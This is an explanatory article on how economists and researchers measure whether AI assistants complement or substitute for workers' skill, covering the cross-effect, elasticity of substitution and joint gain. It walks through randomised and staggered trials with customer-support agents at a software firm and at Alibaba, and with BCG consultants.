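# Measuring whether an AI model complements or replaces the skill of its users

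## What it means to complement or replace a user's skill

An AI model complements a user's skill, such as a lawyer's knowledge of case law or a support agent's knowledge of the product, if its help makes being good at the job matter more. It substitutes for that skill if its help makes being good at the job matter less. Economists have long used these terms for tractors and computers, and they have applied them to AI since chatbots built on large language models reached offices at the end of 2022. Users may well get more done in both cases, which makes it hard to measure which one is happening. If a support agent closes more tickets with a model's help, the ticket count alone doesn't show whether the agent's experience still matters.

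Benchmarks, the usual way of testing a model, do little to show whether it complements or replaces its users' skill, because they score the model on a fixed set of tasks with no person taking part. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, observed that current evaluations commonly test systems without humans, and argued for more tests in which a person and a model solve the tasks together. Suppose a model scores 75 out of 100 at drafting contracts. In one law firm, the novices might copy its drafts and end up nearly level with the veterans. In another, only the veterans might notice the errors in the drafts, and so pull further ahead. Neither that score nor an 85 for the next version would show which of these effects the model has in a given firm.

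### Skill and capability in one function

Economists analyze whether inputs complement or replace each other with a production function, which gives the output for each combination of inputs. Here the inputs are the user's skill s and the model's capability A, so output is Y = f(s, A). Output might be the number of calls resolved or a grader's mark on an essay.

The marginal product of skill is the extra output from a small increase in skill, s, with the model held fixed. If the same increase in s adds more output when the same people have a better model, the model complements their skill. If it adds less, the model substitutes for it. Macmillan's *Alternative Input Combinations*, a page from an economics textbook, defines complements this way for capital and labour, as inputs where more of one increases the marginal product of the other. In symbols, the test is the sign of the cross-partial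 derivative ∂²Y/∂s∂A, or the cross-effect for short. It is positive for a complement, negative for a substitute, and zero for a model that raises output by the same amount at every skill level.

A model can double average output and have either a positive or a negative cross-effect, because the sign doesn't depend on the size of the average gain.

The cross-effect can be negative even when skilled people use the tool better. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models effort e, skill s and AI assistance a as combining into a total input x = e + h(s, a). Output is p(x), a curve that rises but may flatten as x grows. With effort fixed, the cross-effect is p′·h_sa + p″·h_s·h_a, where the subscripts mark derivatives. The first term is positive if skilled people get more out of the assistance. The second is zero or negative because p never bends upwards. So an expert may use the assistant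 more cleverly than a novice does and still gain less from it, because the expert was already on the flatter part of the curve.

Workplace experiments can't measure a derivative directly, so they compare groups. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, define Δ = Y_H − Y_L as the difference in output between high-skill and low-skill workers, and ask how Δ changes as the technology improves. This measures the cross-effect over a large step in skill instead of a tiny one. Most experiments also take a large step in capability, from no model to whichever model the researchers had. Benzell and Myers warn against extrapolating from that step, because in their task-by-task model of automation the sign of the cross-effect can flip as the technology improves.

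Researchers must also choose how to measure the difference between users. Suppose a novice goes from 4 contracts a week to 6 with a model, and an expert from 8 to 11. The difference between them grows from 4 contracts to 5, while the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.8. Benzell and Myers use the plain difference and note that other common inequality measures, such as the Gini coefficient, scale the difference by the overall level. Both approaches are reasonable, but inequality that falls on one measure may rise on the other, so it is worth checking which measure a paper uses.

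### The elasticity of substitution

Much of the economic literature on AI concerns a related but different quantity, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. At σ = 2, a 1 percent rise in the price of labour relative to AI leads firms to use about 2 percent less labour relative to AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) follows the standard convention, under which AI and labour are gross substitutes when σ is above one and gross complements when it is below one.

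It is easy to take "σ above one" for "negative cross-effect", and they are not the same thing. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, give a worked example that happens to expose the difference. Their production function combines technology A and human skill H with equal weights:

Y = [0.5·A^ρ + 0.5·H^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

With 10 units each of AI and human input, output is 10. If an upgrade doubles the AI input, A, to 20, output rises to 13.33 when σ is ½ and to 14.83 when σ is 5. The gain is larger at the higher σ because it depends less on the human input. Steele and Cruz consider technology more likely to displace people when σ is high.

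Before the upgrade, a small increase in H raises output by 0.5 per unit of H in both cases. After it, this rate, the marginal product of skill, rises to about 0.89 when σ is ½ and about 0.54 when σ is 5. In a two-input formula of this kind, where doubling both inputs doubles output, a better technology never lowers the marginal product of skill, however high σ is. But σ does determine whether the upgrade raises or lowers the human share of output. That share starts at one half, rises to two thirds when σ is ½, and falls to about 36 percent when σ is 5, even though each unit of skill then adds slightly more output than before.

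With a third input, more AI can again lower the marginal product of labour. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) puts AI and labour in one bundle, with elasticity σ between them, and combines the bundle with other capital, with elasticity σ_o. More AI then raises the marginal product of labour if and only if 1/σ is greater than s_K/σ_o, where s_K is the share of output that goes to the other capital. If that share is one third and σ_o = 1, AI is a complement in the cross-effect sense as long as σ is below 3. An estimate of σ = 1.5 would therefore imply that AI and labour are gross substitutes but, in that economy, still complements by the cross-effect test.

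The cross-effect is more useful than σ for measuring what a model does to its users, because an experiment can estimate it by comparing people, whereas σ describes how firms respond to prices.

### Four questions about one model

Researchers ask four different questions about a model and its users: whether the user does better with the model, whether a more skilled user gains more or less than a less skilled one, whether the user and model together do better than the model alone, and whether the market pays more for the skill. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to the rest. An invented example shows how the first three differ. A novice and an expert take the same test, scored out of 100, with and without a model, and the model also takes it alone.

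| | Alone | With the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Expert | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Skill gap (expert minus novice) | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Model with no user | 75 | | |

Both people do better with the model. Uplift, the change in a user's output caused by access to a model, is 30 points for the novice and 10 for the expert. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects contradictory uses of the word. The research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute uses "uplift studies" for tests of how far AI could help bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next. The guidelines would also reserve it for gains, though a single word that covers losses too would be convenient, because some users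 do worse with a model.

Uplift doesn't measure what the user contributed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that in some experiments many users simply pasted in the AI's responses, so the gains may come more from handing over the task than from improved skill. The invented novice scored 70 with the model, an uplift of 30, but would have scored 75 by pasting in its answers untouched. The novice's own changes therefore lowered the score by 5 points on balance.

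The expert scores higher with the model than without it, but the expert's lead over the novice shrinks from 40 points to 20. This narrowing is called skill compression, and by the cross-effect test the model substitutes for whatever separates the expert from the novice. The ratio of their scores supports the same conclusion, falling from 2 to about 1.3. Comparing this model with no model can't show whether the next model would shrink the lead further.

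Many studies never measure the model's score alone, here 75, which is needed to tell whether the pair beats the model. Joint gain is the pair's score minus the better of the two separate scores. For the expert it is 90 − 80 = 10, and for the novice it is 70 − 75 = −5. An employer who cares only about this test, and who has the model anyway, gains nothing from adding the novice. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page that accompanies Haupt and Brynjolfsson's paper, writes the pair's performance as f(K, L), where K is the model's token budget and L is minutes of human time. It proposes reporting f(0, L), f(K, 0) and f(K, L) side by side, so that testers can measure the extra output from one more human minute. But minutes don't measure skill. In the example, adding a novice's time to the model lowers the score and adding an expert's raises it, so the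 function has to be estimated for each kind of user.

### Two meanings of "complementarity"

The vocabulary causes the most trouble with joint gain, because researchers who study people working with AI call it "complementarity", a word economists use for the cross-effect. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the usual definition, which is that a team achieves complementarity if L_HAI < min{L_H, L_AI}, where L_H, L_AI and L_HAI are the errors of the human, the AI and the two together on some set of cases. Other authors call the same thing "synergy". Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, split it into two conditions. The final decisions must be right more often than the person's unaided ones, and more often than the model's. The novice in the table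 meets the first condition but not the second. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls beating the unaided person "human augmentation" and keeps "synergy" for beating both the person and the model.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and language models made stock-ordering decisions, in each case starting from the recommendation of a conventional ordering algorithm. People working with a language model averaged 0.5338. The better of the two other arrangements, people without a language model or a language model without people, averaged 0.4842. The joint gain is the difference, 0.0496, or about 10 percent. Because even the "human-only" arm had the algorithm's advice, the comparison isolates what the language model and the person added to each other and doesn't measure unaided judgment.

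The economists' sense of complementarity and this one can disagree in both directions. The expert in the table achieves complementarity with a model that, by the cross-effect test, substitutes for the expert's skill. Conversely, a different model might score 97 alone, lift a novice from 40 to 50 and lift an expert from 80 to 95. An economist would call this model a complement to skill because it widens the gap between the two people from 40 to 45. But there is no complementarity in the other sense, because neither person improves on the model's 97. Whatever the sign of the cross-effect, the expert's skill seems unlikely to keep its value for long if an employer is free to run the model alone.

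Joint gain is a relative standard, as Ferrario and colleagues stress, so a poor model and an unskilled person can meet it by performing slightly less badly together than alone. The yes-or-no version ignores the size of the gain and the time and attention it took. Joint gain also depends on how capable models currently are. According to the theory in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), joint gains are possible only if a model becomes strong enough to help users before it becomes strong enough to replace them.

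### What the market pays

Test scores can't settle how an AI model will affect wages. How much employers will pay for a skill depends on how many other people can now supply it and how much more of the work customers want once it gets cheaper, and a test doesn't measure either.

The cross-effect still has a counterpart in pay, if we distinguish the price of a skill from the level of wages. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) treats the knowledge people acquire at school, E, and the knowledge AI supplies, M, as interchangeable, and adds them into a single input, Z = E + M. As M grows, E becomes a smaller fraction of Z, and a further year of schooling raises pay by a smaller percentage, though educated workers may still earn more than before.

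The data are US earnings from 2018 to June 2026. In the occupations most exposed to AI, a year of schooling was associated with about 7.5 log points of extra pay before ChatGPT's release (a log point is roughly one percent). After the release, that premium fell by 0.55 log points relative to the least exposed occupations. The premium for a year of work experience rose by 0.26 log points for people three years into their careers and fell by 0.12 for people twenty-five years in. So AI may substitute for one of a worker's skills and complement another, and whether it replaces skill depends on which skill is meant.

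### How researchers get the numbers

The table above gives each person's score both with the model and without it. Real studies seldom have both scores, because someone who has already done a task with a model can't do it afresh without one. Researchers instead compare a group that uses the model with a group that doesn't, and the comparison is less reliable the more the groups differ in other ways. For example, if the most motivated staff adopt a new tool first, their higher output may come from their motivation rather than the tool.

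A randomised trial deals with this by assigning access to the model at random. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so the difference in their output estimates the uplift from access. To learn about the skill gap, researchers must also measure everyone's skill before assigning access. To measure joint gain, they must run the model by itself on the same tasks with the same graders. Almost no trial of this kind can measure effects on wages.

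Each estimate comes with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would contain the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repeats of the trial. Suppose the novice and expert groups are the same size, and the uplift is 30 points for novices and 10 for experts, each with a margin of 8 points. The intervals then run from 22 to 38 and from 2 to 18. The average uplift is 20 points, with a margin of about 6. The difference between the two uplifts, which is the change in the skill gap, is also 20 points, but its margin is about 11, twice as wide. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so estimating the difference as precisely as the average takes four times as many people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same factor of four as a planning rule. A trial can therefore be large enough to establish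 that a model helps but much too small to show whom it helps more, which is the comparison that bears on whether the model complements or replaces skill.

The guidelines also warn that people in the no-model group may open a chatbot on their own phones, which usually makes the measured uplift too small. They recommend logging what people actually used but, for the main analysis, keeping everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

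Employers often refuse to assign a tool at random. Some instead give it to one team after another over several months. In a staggered rollout comparison, researchers compare the change in output of teams that have just received the tool with the change over the same weeks in teams still waiting. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that output would have changed alike in both sets of teams without the tool. Levy Yeyati and colleagues make the same assumption in their before-and-after comparison of occupations. They check it using the years before ChatGPT, when the schooling premium showed no sign of diverging between exposed and less exposed occupations. This evidence supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. In a staggered rollout, the assumption would fail if a manager gave the tool first to teams having a bad month, because those teams would probably have recovered anyway and researchers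 would wrongly attribute the recovery to the tool.

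## Customer-support agents with an AI assistant

Customer support suits this measurement because firms already record the conversations and time the staff. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) uses such records from a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small American firms. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2025. It is probably the best-known evidence that an AI model helps weak workers more than strong ones.

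### The firm and the tool

Most of the company's support agents work in the Philippines and answer technical questions by chat. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, and agents spend most of it working out what has gone wrong. Top agents are better at this, partly because they ask more questions before they offer a solution. New agents need a lot of coaching, and industry estimates suggest that 60 percent of contact-centre agents leave each year.

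A separate company built the assistant on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. It trained the model further on past support conversations labeled with outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long that took. It gave extra weight to conversations by top performers. During a live chat, the assistant shows the agent suggested replies and links to the firm's internal technical documents. Only the agent sees them, and the agent can send, edit or ignore them. The assistant offers nothing on topics with too little training data.

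The records cover 3 million chats and 5,172 agents, of whom only 1,636 ever had the tool. Agents got access one by one because each first had to take a three-hour course, which only two people taught. In the average team, the share of agents with the tool rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to 70 percent by January 2021.

### The average gain

The main outcome is the number of customer issues an agent resolves per hour. It rises if agents finish chats faster, handle more chats at once or resolve a larger share of them.

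Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 issues per hour, and agents who never got it resolved 1.7. But the first group resolved 2.0 per hour before getting the tool, so the raw difference overstates the tool's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used a staggered rollout comparison and adjusted for time in the job. They estimated a gain of 0.30 issues per hour, or 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.37.

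Managers decided who took the course first, and they may have picked people who were about to improve anyway. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran the estimate using the date when the first person on an agent's team got access, which doesn't depend on the manager's view of that agent. The estimated gain was larger, at 0.55. In a pilot of about 50 workers, the firm assigned access at random, and the effects were similar. But the researchers had no data on the pilot's control group and had to compare the treated workers with all the other agents, so the pilot is weaker evidence than random assignment would suggest.

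Nearly all of the gain came from speed. Chats got 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled about 15 percent more of them per hour, partly by working on several at once. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and customer satisfaction didn't change.

### Who gained and who didn't

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction over the three months before they got the AI assistant. With it, the lowest fifth resolved 0.5 more issues per hour, a 36 percent increase, which implies that they started at about 1.4. The highest fifth showed no significant change in that rate. They handled slightly more chats per hour, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of them, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

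The results by tenure were similar. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 issues per hour, while agents with more than a year's tenure gained none. These veterans finished chats a little faster, but with small, statistically significant losses in quality. The comparisons by skill and by tenure each held the other trait fixed, so less skilled veterans and skilled newcomers could both gain.

By the cross-effect test, the tool substituted for the skill these agents had when it arrived. The gap shrinks whether measured as a difference or a ratio, because the bottom agents improved while the top agents stayed level. The raw figures are evidence against the possibility that agents ranked low after a bad few months would have recovered without the tool, since output rose after its arrival in the top third of agents as well as the bottom third.

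Agents who had the tool from their first day started at about 1.8 issues per hour, like everyone else, but reached 2.5 after two months and passed 3 after five. Agents who never had it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. The tool reduced the advantage of experience gained before it arrived, but agents who started with it gained more output from each early month on the job than agents without it. The evidence for the second finding is weaker because it comes from comparing raw averages, and the agents with the tool were not a random group.

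The 2023 working paper, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised that November, had slightly different numbers. It covered 5,179 agents and found an average gain of 14 percent, with 34 percent for novice and low-skilled agents. The published article gives 30 percent for less skilled and less experienced agents taken together. The abstract's account of experts changed more, from "minimal impact" in 2023 to small gains in speed and small declines in quality in the published version. NBER's *Measuring the Productivity Impact of Generative AI*, a summary of the working paper, had already mentioned zero or small negative effects on the most able agents, but someone who read only the early abstract would miss them.

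### How the tool helped novices

Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the explanation that the assistant learned top agents' habits from their conversations and passed them on to everyone else. The first part is known from the tool's design, because the developers deliberately gave top performers' chats more weight. The rest is inferred from patterns in the data, and some of these inferences are better supported than others.

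Agents who followed more of the suggestions gained more, as we would expect if the suggestions cause the benefit. Agents followed 38 percent of suggestions on average. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month gained about 10 percent, and the fifth who followed the most gained close to 25 percent. But agents chose how often to follow suggestions, so those who followed more may have had more to gain.

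The tool also helped agents most with the subjects they had seen least. It cut chat time by about 10 percent on the most common subjects, payroll and account access, by 14 percent on moderately rare ones, and by 11 percent on the rarest, where it had little training data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then held a subject's overall frequency fixed and looked at how often each agent had personally dealt with it. The tool cut chat time by 15 percent on the subjects an agent had seen least and by 10 percent on those the agent had seen most, as one would expect if it substitutes for experience.

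The agents' writing changed too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues converted the chats to numerical vectors and computed their similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Without the tool, the similarity between high-skill and low-skill agents held steady at 0.55. With it, the similarity rose to 0.61. This rise is larger than it looks, because even the same top agent's text from before and after the tool has a similarity of only 0.67. The two groups would also grow more alike if both pasted in the same suggestions, so the more informative result is that the low-skill agents' text changed more than the top performers' did. The convergence may also reflect changes in what customers asked about, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call it only suggestive.

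None of this shows whether novices learned anything or just relied on the suggestions. The tool's occasional outages offer some evidence because each one acts as a small withdrawal test, which measures what users can do after they lose access to the model. On the morning of 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's load test brought the system down and almost no suggestions appeared.

During outages, agents who had been using the tool still finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster than before they got it. They were barely faster if the outage came after one month with the tool, but clearly faster if it came after three. Agents improved only if they had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who had mostly ignored them were no faster in outages, however long they'd had access.

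The growth with exposure looks like learning, but the size of the effect is hard to take at face value. Chats were only 10 to 15 percent shorter when the tool was working, so the estimates, taken literally, imply that agents worked faster without its suggestions. More likely, the estimates are noisy because outages were rare, or the chats during outages were unusual. The records also don't show whether individual chats were resolved, so an agent who rushed customers would look like one who had learned. The outage results make it plausible that part of the gain came from learning, but they don't show how much.

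Other effects suggest that novices needed less support. Customers asked to speak to a manager almost 25 percent less often, and the drop appears to be concentrated among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents in their first six months were also less likely to quit, but that estimate can't account for individual differences, and the firm may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

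### Paying the people whose work trains the tool

The top agents supplied the most valuable training conversations but benefited least from the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experts gain little from being shown their own best practices. The drop in quality may come from distraction, or from the temptation to accept a decent suggestion instead of working out a better reply. Despite this drop, top agents came to follow the suggestions more over time, just as quickly as everyone else.

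That is also a problem for the tool, because if experts increasingly send what the model proposes, the next round of training data will contain fewer original solutions. No sign of this appeared during the study, where agents who got a later version of the model gained about as much in their first month as those who got an earlier one. But the product and the customers' questions were fairly stable. After a major software change, old conversations would be a poor guide, and the firm would need someone to work out the new answers.

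Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that an agent's productivity now includes the training data he or she produces, and that pay schemes which reward this could become important. The firm's existing pay scheme rewarded it only incidentally. Managers estimated that bonuses, which depended on targets such as chats per hour, made up 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay. Agents earned no more for a reply that later helped many novices than for any other resolved chat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't propose a particular scheme, though one manager told them that some contact centres already have skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. Firms can pay for this work more easily than for past conversations, which they already have and so have little reason to buy.

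The managers thought the tool had probably raised bonuses, but said firms often raise the targets when too many people hit them. An expert whose output hadn't changed could then lose money because the novices got faster. So an expert's skill can become less valuable for serving customers and more valuable as a source of examples, but issues resolved per hour measures only its value in serving customers.

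### What the study could not measure

The study didn't measure how well the assistant would have done without an agent (a model-alone baseline), so the joint gain can't be calculated. Agents ignored most of the assistant's suggestions, and it's impossible to tell how often they were right to do so. A GPT-3 assistant would probably have done badly on its own, since it normally had no suggestion in 30 to 40 percent of chats, but this is a guess about a tool from 2020 and is weak evidence about current models.

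Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had no data on wages, hiring or how many agents the firm wanted. They roughly estimated that the firm could handle the same number of issues with 12 percent fewer hours of work. Whether it would cut those hours depends on how many more customers would ask for help if the service got better. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* in August that overseas call-centre employment was still growing.

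### Later trials

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has since run a large randomised trial, which the software firm didn't do. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 agents who dealt with refunds, returns and deliveries on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Access cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9 percent, but the length of the whole chat by only 1.1 percent. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points out of 5. Customers came back with the same problem within three days as often as before, perhaps because company rules on what agents may offer hadn't changed.

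The average effect was small, but it varied widely between agents. Among the fifth with the lowest ratings before the trial, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers came back. Each group was compared with control agents from the same fifth, so regression to the mean can't explain these changes.

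Even the top fifth of agents had less than a year's tenure, and the average across the trial was about four months. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted the way the better agents worked. When these agents used it, they spent about 27 percent more time away in other chats (an estimate that is only borderline significant), they replied more slowly, and more customers returned within ten minutes. If this explanation is right, the quality losses among top agents are as much evidence about juggling several chats at once as about the value of their skill.

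According to *AI and jobs*, a telemarketing experiment with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers found that skilled agents benefited most from AI, the opposite of the result for assistants that suggest replies. The AI spoke to customers first and screened out the uninterested ones, so the human agents got the harder conversations. The less skilled agents took longer over their calls. The review concludes that dividing the work between AI and people favours experts, while side-by-side help favours novices. This is more a reasonable hypothesis than an established rule, because the experiment had so few sales agents and the firms and products being compared differed in many other ways.

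The best later trial of automated handling also comes from Alibaba. In August 2024, the company had an AI agent handle some chats on its own from start to finish, while a human worker watched and could take over. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 302 randomly chosen workers who supervised the AI with 345 who handled every chat themselves. Only about 6 percent of chats, all on standardised problems, were eligible for the AI.

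Eligible chats took 16.8 percent less time under the AI and its supervisors, and customers didn't come back significantly more often, but ratings fell by 0.41 points. What happened depended on whether and why a person stepped in:

| What happened in the chat | Share of AI-run chats | Chat length | Customer rating (out of 5) | Repeat contacts within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | no clear change |
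| Software flagged a problem beyond the AI's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (borderline) |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6 points |

The changes are relative to similar chats that people handled from start to finish. In the chats it finished alone, the AI seems to have solved problems about as well as a person would, and much faster, but customers liked it less. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its communication style. The first row is the closest these trials come to a model-alone baseline, but it makes the AI look better than it was because it leaves out every chat in which a person had to step in. A real baseline would have required some customers to use the AI with no supervisor, which Alibaba didn't try. Models have also improved a great deal since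 August 2024, so a current system could probably finish more than 35 percent of chats alone.

The workers' own skill mattered most when the AI had failed. They recovered well from technical failures, but when the software called them in to calm a frustrated customer, they wrote fewer messages and put less effort into finding a solution. Their ratings on chats that didn't involve the AI rose by 0.09 points, apparently because they had more attention to give them. If the AI takes over more of the standard chats, non-standard chats will make up a larger share of the agents' work, and the telemarketing result suggests that skill could matter more there.

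Evidence from a fully automated arm has to come from outside customer support. Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then read the results and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, and those hired were no less productive. Henkel attributes this to consistency, because the AI ran more structured interviews than a large group of recruiters did and so gave the recruiters making hiring decisions better information to compare.

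## Consultants doing their own work and other specialists' work

The customer-support trials compared agents with other agents doing the same job. In many offices, people also rely on colleagues with different skills. A consultant who needs a statistical model asks a data scientist to build it, and an engineer with an idea for a product asks someone in marketing whether it would sell. A model might make the consultant more productive and the data scientist less necessary, and a trial that observes only consultants would not measure the effect on data scientists. Researchers have run three large trials of this kind of work, all with versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

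### Consultants doing their usual work

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 758 early-career consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG helped to design the trial and collected the data. The study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in *Organization Science* in March 2026.

Every consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 as of the end of April 2023, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on writing good prompts. BCG told supervisors who the top 20 percent were, which could affect bonuses.

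About half of the consultants, 385, worked on inventing a shoe for a neglected market. They worked through up to 18 tasks, such as brainstorming ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts on these tasks. Graders who didn't know which consultants had used AI marked each answer out of 10.

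The other 373 consultants advised the head of an invented company on which of its brands had the most potential to grow. They had a spreadsheet of figures, along with notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. BCG and the researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant only pasted in the instructions and the files.

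| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average mark out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: mark for coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |

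On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 users finished more of the work and did it about a quarter faster. Their marks were 30 percent higher without the prompt training and 34 percent higher with it. Graders with experience in footwear design later re-marked the answers and found slightly larger gains.

On the brand case, GPT-4 users were also faster, but they were right less often, by 14 percentage points without the prompt training and 24 with it. (The average fall of 19 percent in the abstract is also in percentage points.) GPT-4 would have got the case wrong by itself, so the joint gain was the same as the uplift, −14 points without the training and −24 with it.

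Dell'Acqua and colleagues also split the AI users on the shoe tasks into two halves by baseline score. Both halves did better with GPT-4, and the bottom half improved more, which the researchers describe as narrowing the gap between skill levels. The evidence for this narrowing is weaker than the evidence for the average gain, because it compares each AI user's marks on the shoe tasks with their own marks on the baseline task, which was about launching a new drink. Someone who did badly on the baseline task partly through bad luck would probably have done better on the shoe tasks even without AI. The Alibaba trial of support agents avoided this problem.

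The overall spread of marks didn't shrink either. The standard deviation, which measures how far marks typically lie from the average, was 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the prompt training. The spread also reflects how well each person happened to use the tool, so it doesn't measure the skill gap alone. Some skill compression on the shoe tasks is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

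### Why the effect changed sign

A simple model explains how the same tool could help with one task and hurt with another. Suppose a consultant working alone is right with probability u, the AI model is right with probability m, and the consultant adopts the AI's answer in a fraction r of cases. The consultant's accuracy with AI is then (1 − r)u + rm, and the uplift is

r(m − u).

The uplift is positive if the AI is better than the consultant at that task and negative if it's worse. How often the consultant defers to the AI affects only its size. On the brand case, m was close to zero and u was about 0.84, so the observed falls imply that r was about 0.16 for consultants without the prompt training and 0.29 for those with it. Real consultants surely didn't behave this neatly, but the calculation shows that the group's results could have fallen by this much even if most of them did their own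 analysis.

Under this formula, if everyone defers to the AI at the same rate r, an extra point of unaided accuracy adds only 1 − r points with the AI, so the AI substitutes for skill however accurate it is. It can complement skill only if better consultants are also better at judging when to rely on it. The published regressions for the brand case adjust for each consultant's baseline result, but they don't test whether stronger consultants rejected the AI's wrong answer more often. So we know that GPT-4 lowered output on this task, but not whether it made skill matter more or less.

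Judging when to rely on GPT-4 was hard because the two sets of tasks were meant to be about equally difficult for a person. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI can and can't do a "jagged frontier" because it doesn't follow human ideas of difficulty. On the brand case, graders who hadn't been given the right answer rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong, so a manager would have had less reason to suspect a mistake. The prompt training may have lowered accuracy further, though the 10-point difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

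The brand case was a single task, which the researchers chose after several rounds of pretesting because GPT-4 failed at it. The trial therefore shows that uplift can be negative, but it doesn't measure how often consultants meet such tasks in a normal week. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also note that any given task may come within a new model's abilities. A current model might well spot the details in the interviews, and the uplift would then be positive for the same consultants on the same case.

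### Consultants doing data scientists' work

In a later trial at BCG, described in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants three tasks for which the firm would normally bring in a data scientist. Most of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics.

The trial took place in March and April 2024. One group got ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a data analysis feature, and up to 20 minutes of training. The control group got training in Google, Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers) and similar resources, and BCG asked them not to use AI. Each consultant did two of the three tasks and had 90 minutes for each.

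The coding task was to write a Python program that cleaned and merged two sales datasets and found the top five customers. In the statistics task, consultants corrected a faulty analysis plan, interpreted plots and calculated probabilities. In the prediction task, they used past international football results to estimate how predictable each match was. BCG's data scientists designed all three tasks with a research team at OpenAI and made sure that ChatGPT would get the answers wrong if a consultant gave it the whole question.

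Forty-four BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI, as a benchmark. The table shows scores relative to their average, so −63 means 63 percentage points below it.

| Task | Consultants without ChatGPT | Consultants with ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 17 |

According to BCG's article on the trial, even consultants who had never written code reached 84 percent of the data scientists' benchmark on the coding task with ChatGPT, compared with 29 percent without it. But the score gives credit for each correct step. Only five ChatGPT users got the final answer right, and nobody in the control group did. The paper's earlier version, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, described the ChatGPT users as doing as well as the data scientists on this task, but the abstract of the current version rejects the idea that they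 matched the experts.

The paper gives several participant counts, which refer to different stages of the trial. Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned 986 consultants, 493 to each group. Only 573 began the first survey, and this is the number in the current abstract. Of those, 511 submitted a first task and 487 submitted both, 260 with ChatGPT and 227 without. The main results come from these 487, and since each person did two of the three tasks, each task has about 300 participants. (One table in the earlier version gives a starting total of 983, apparently a slip, since its two groups add up to 986.)

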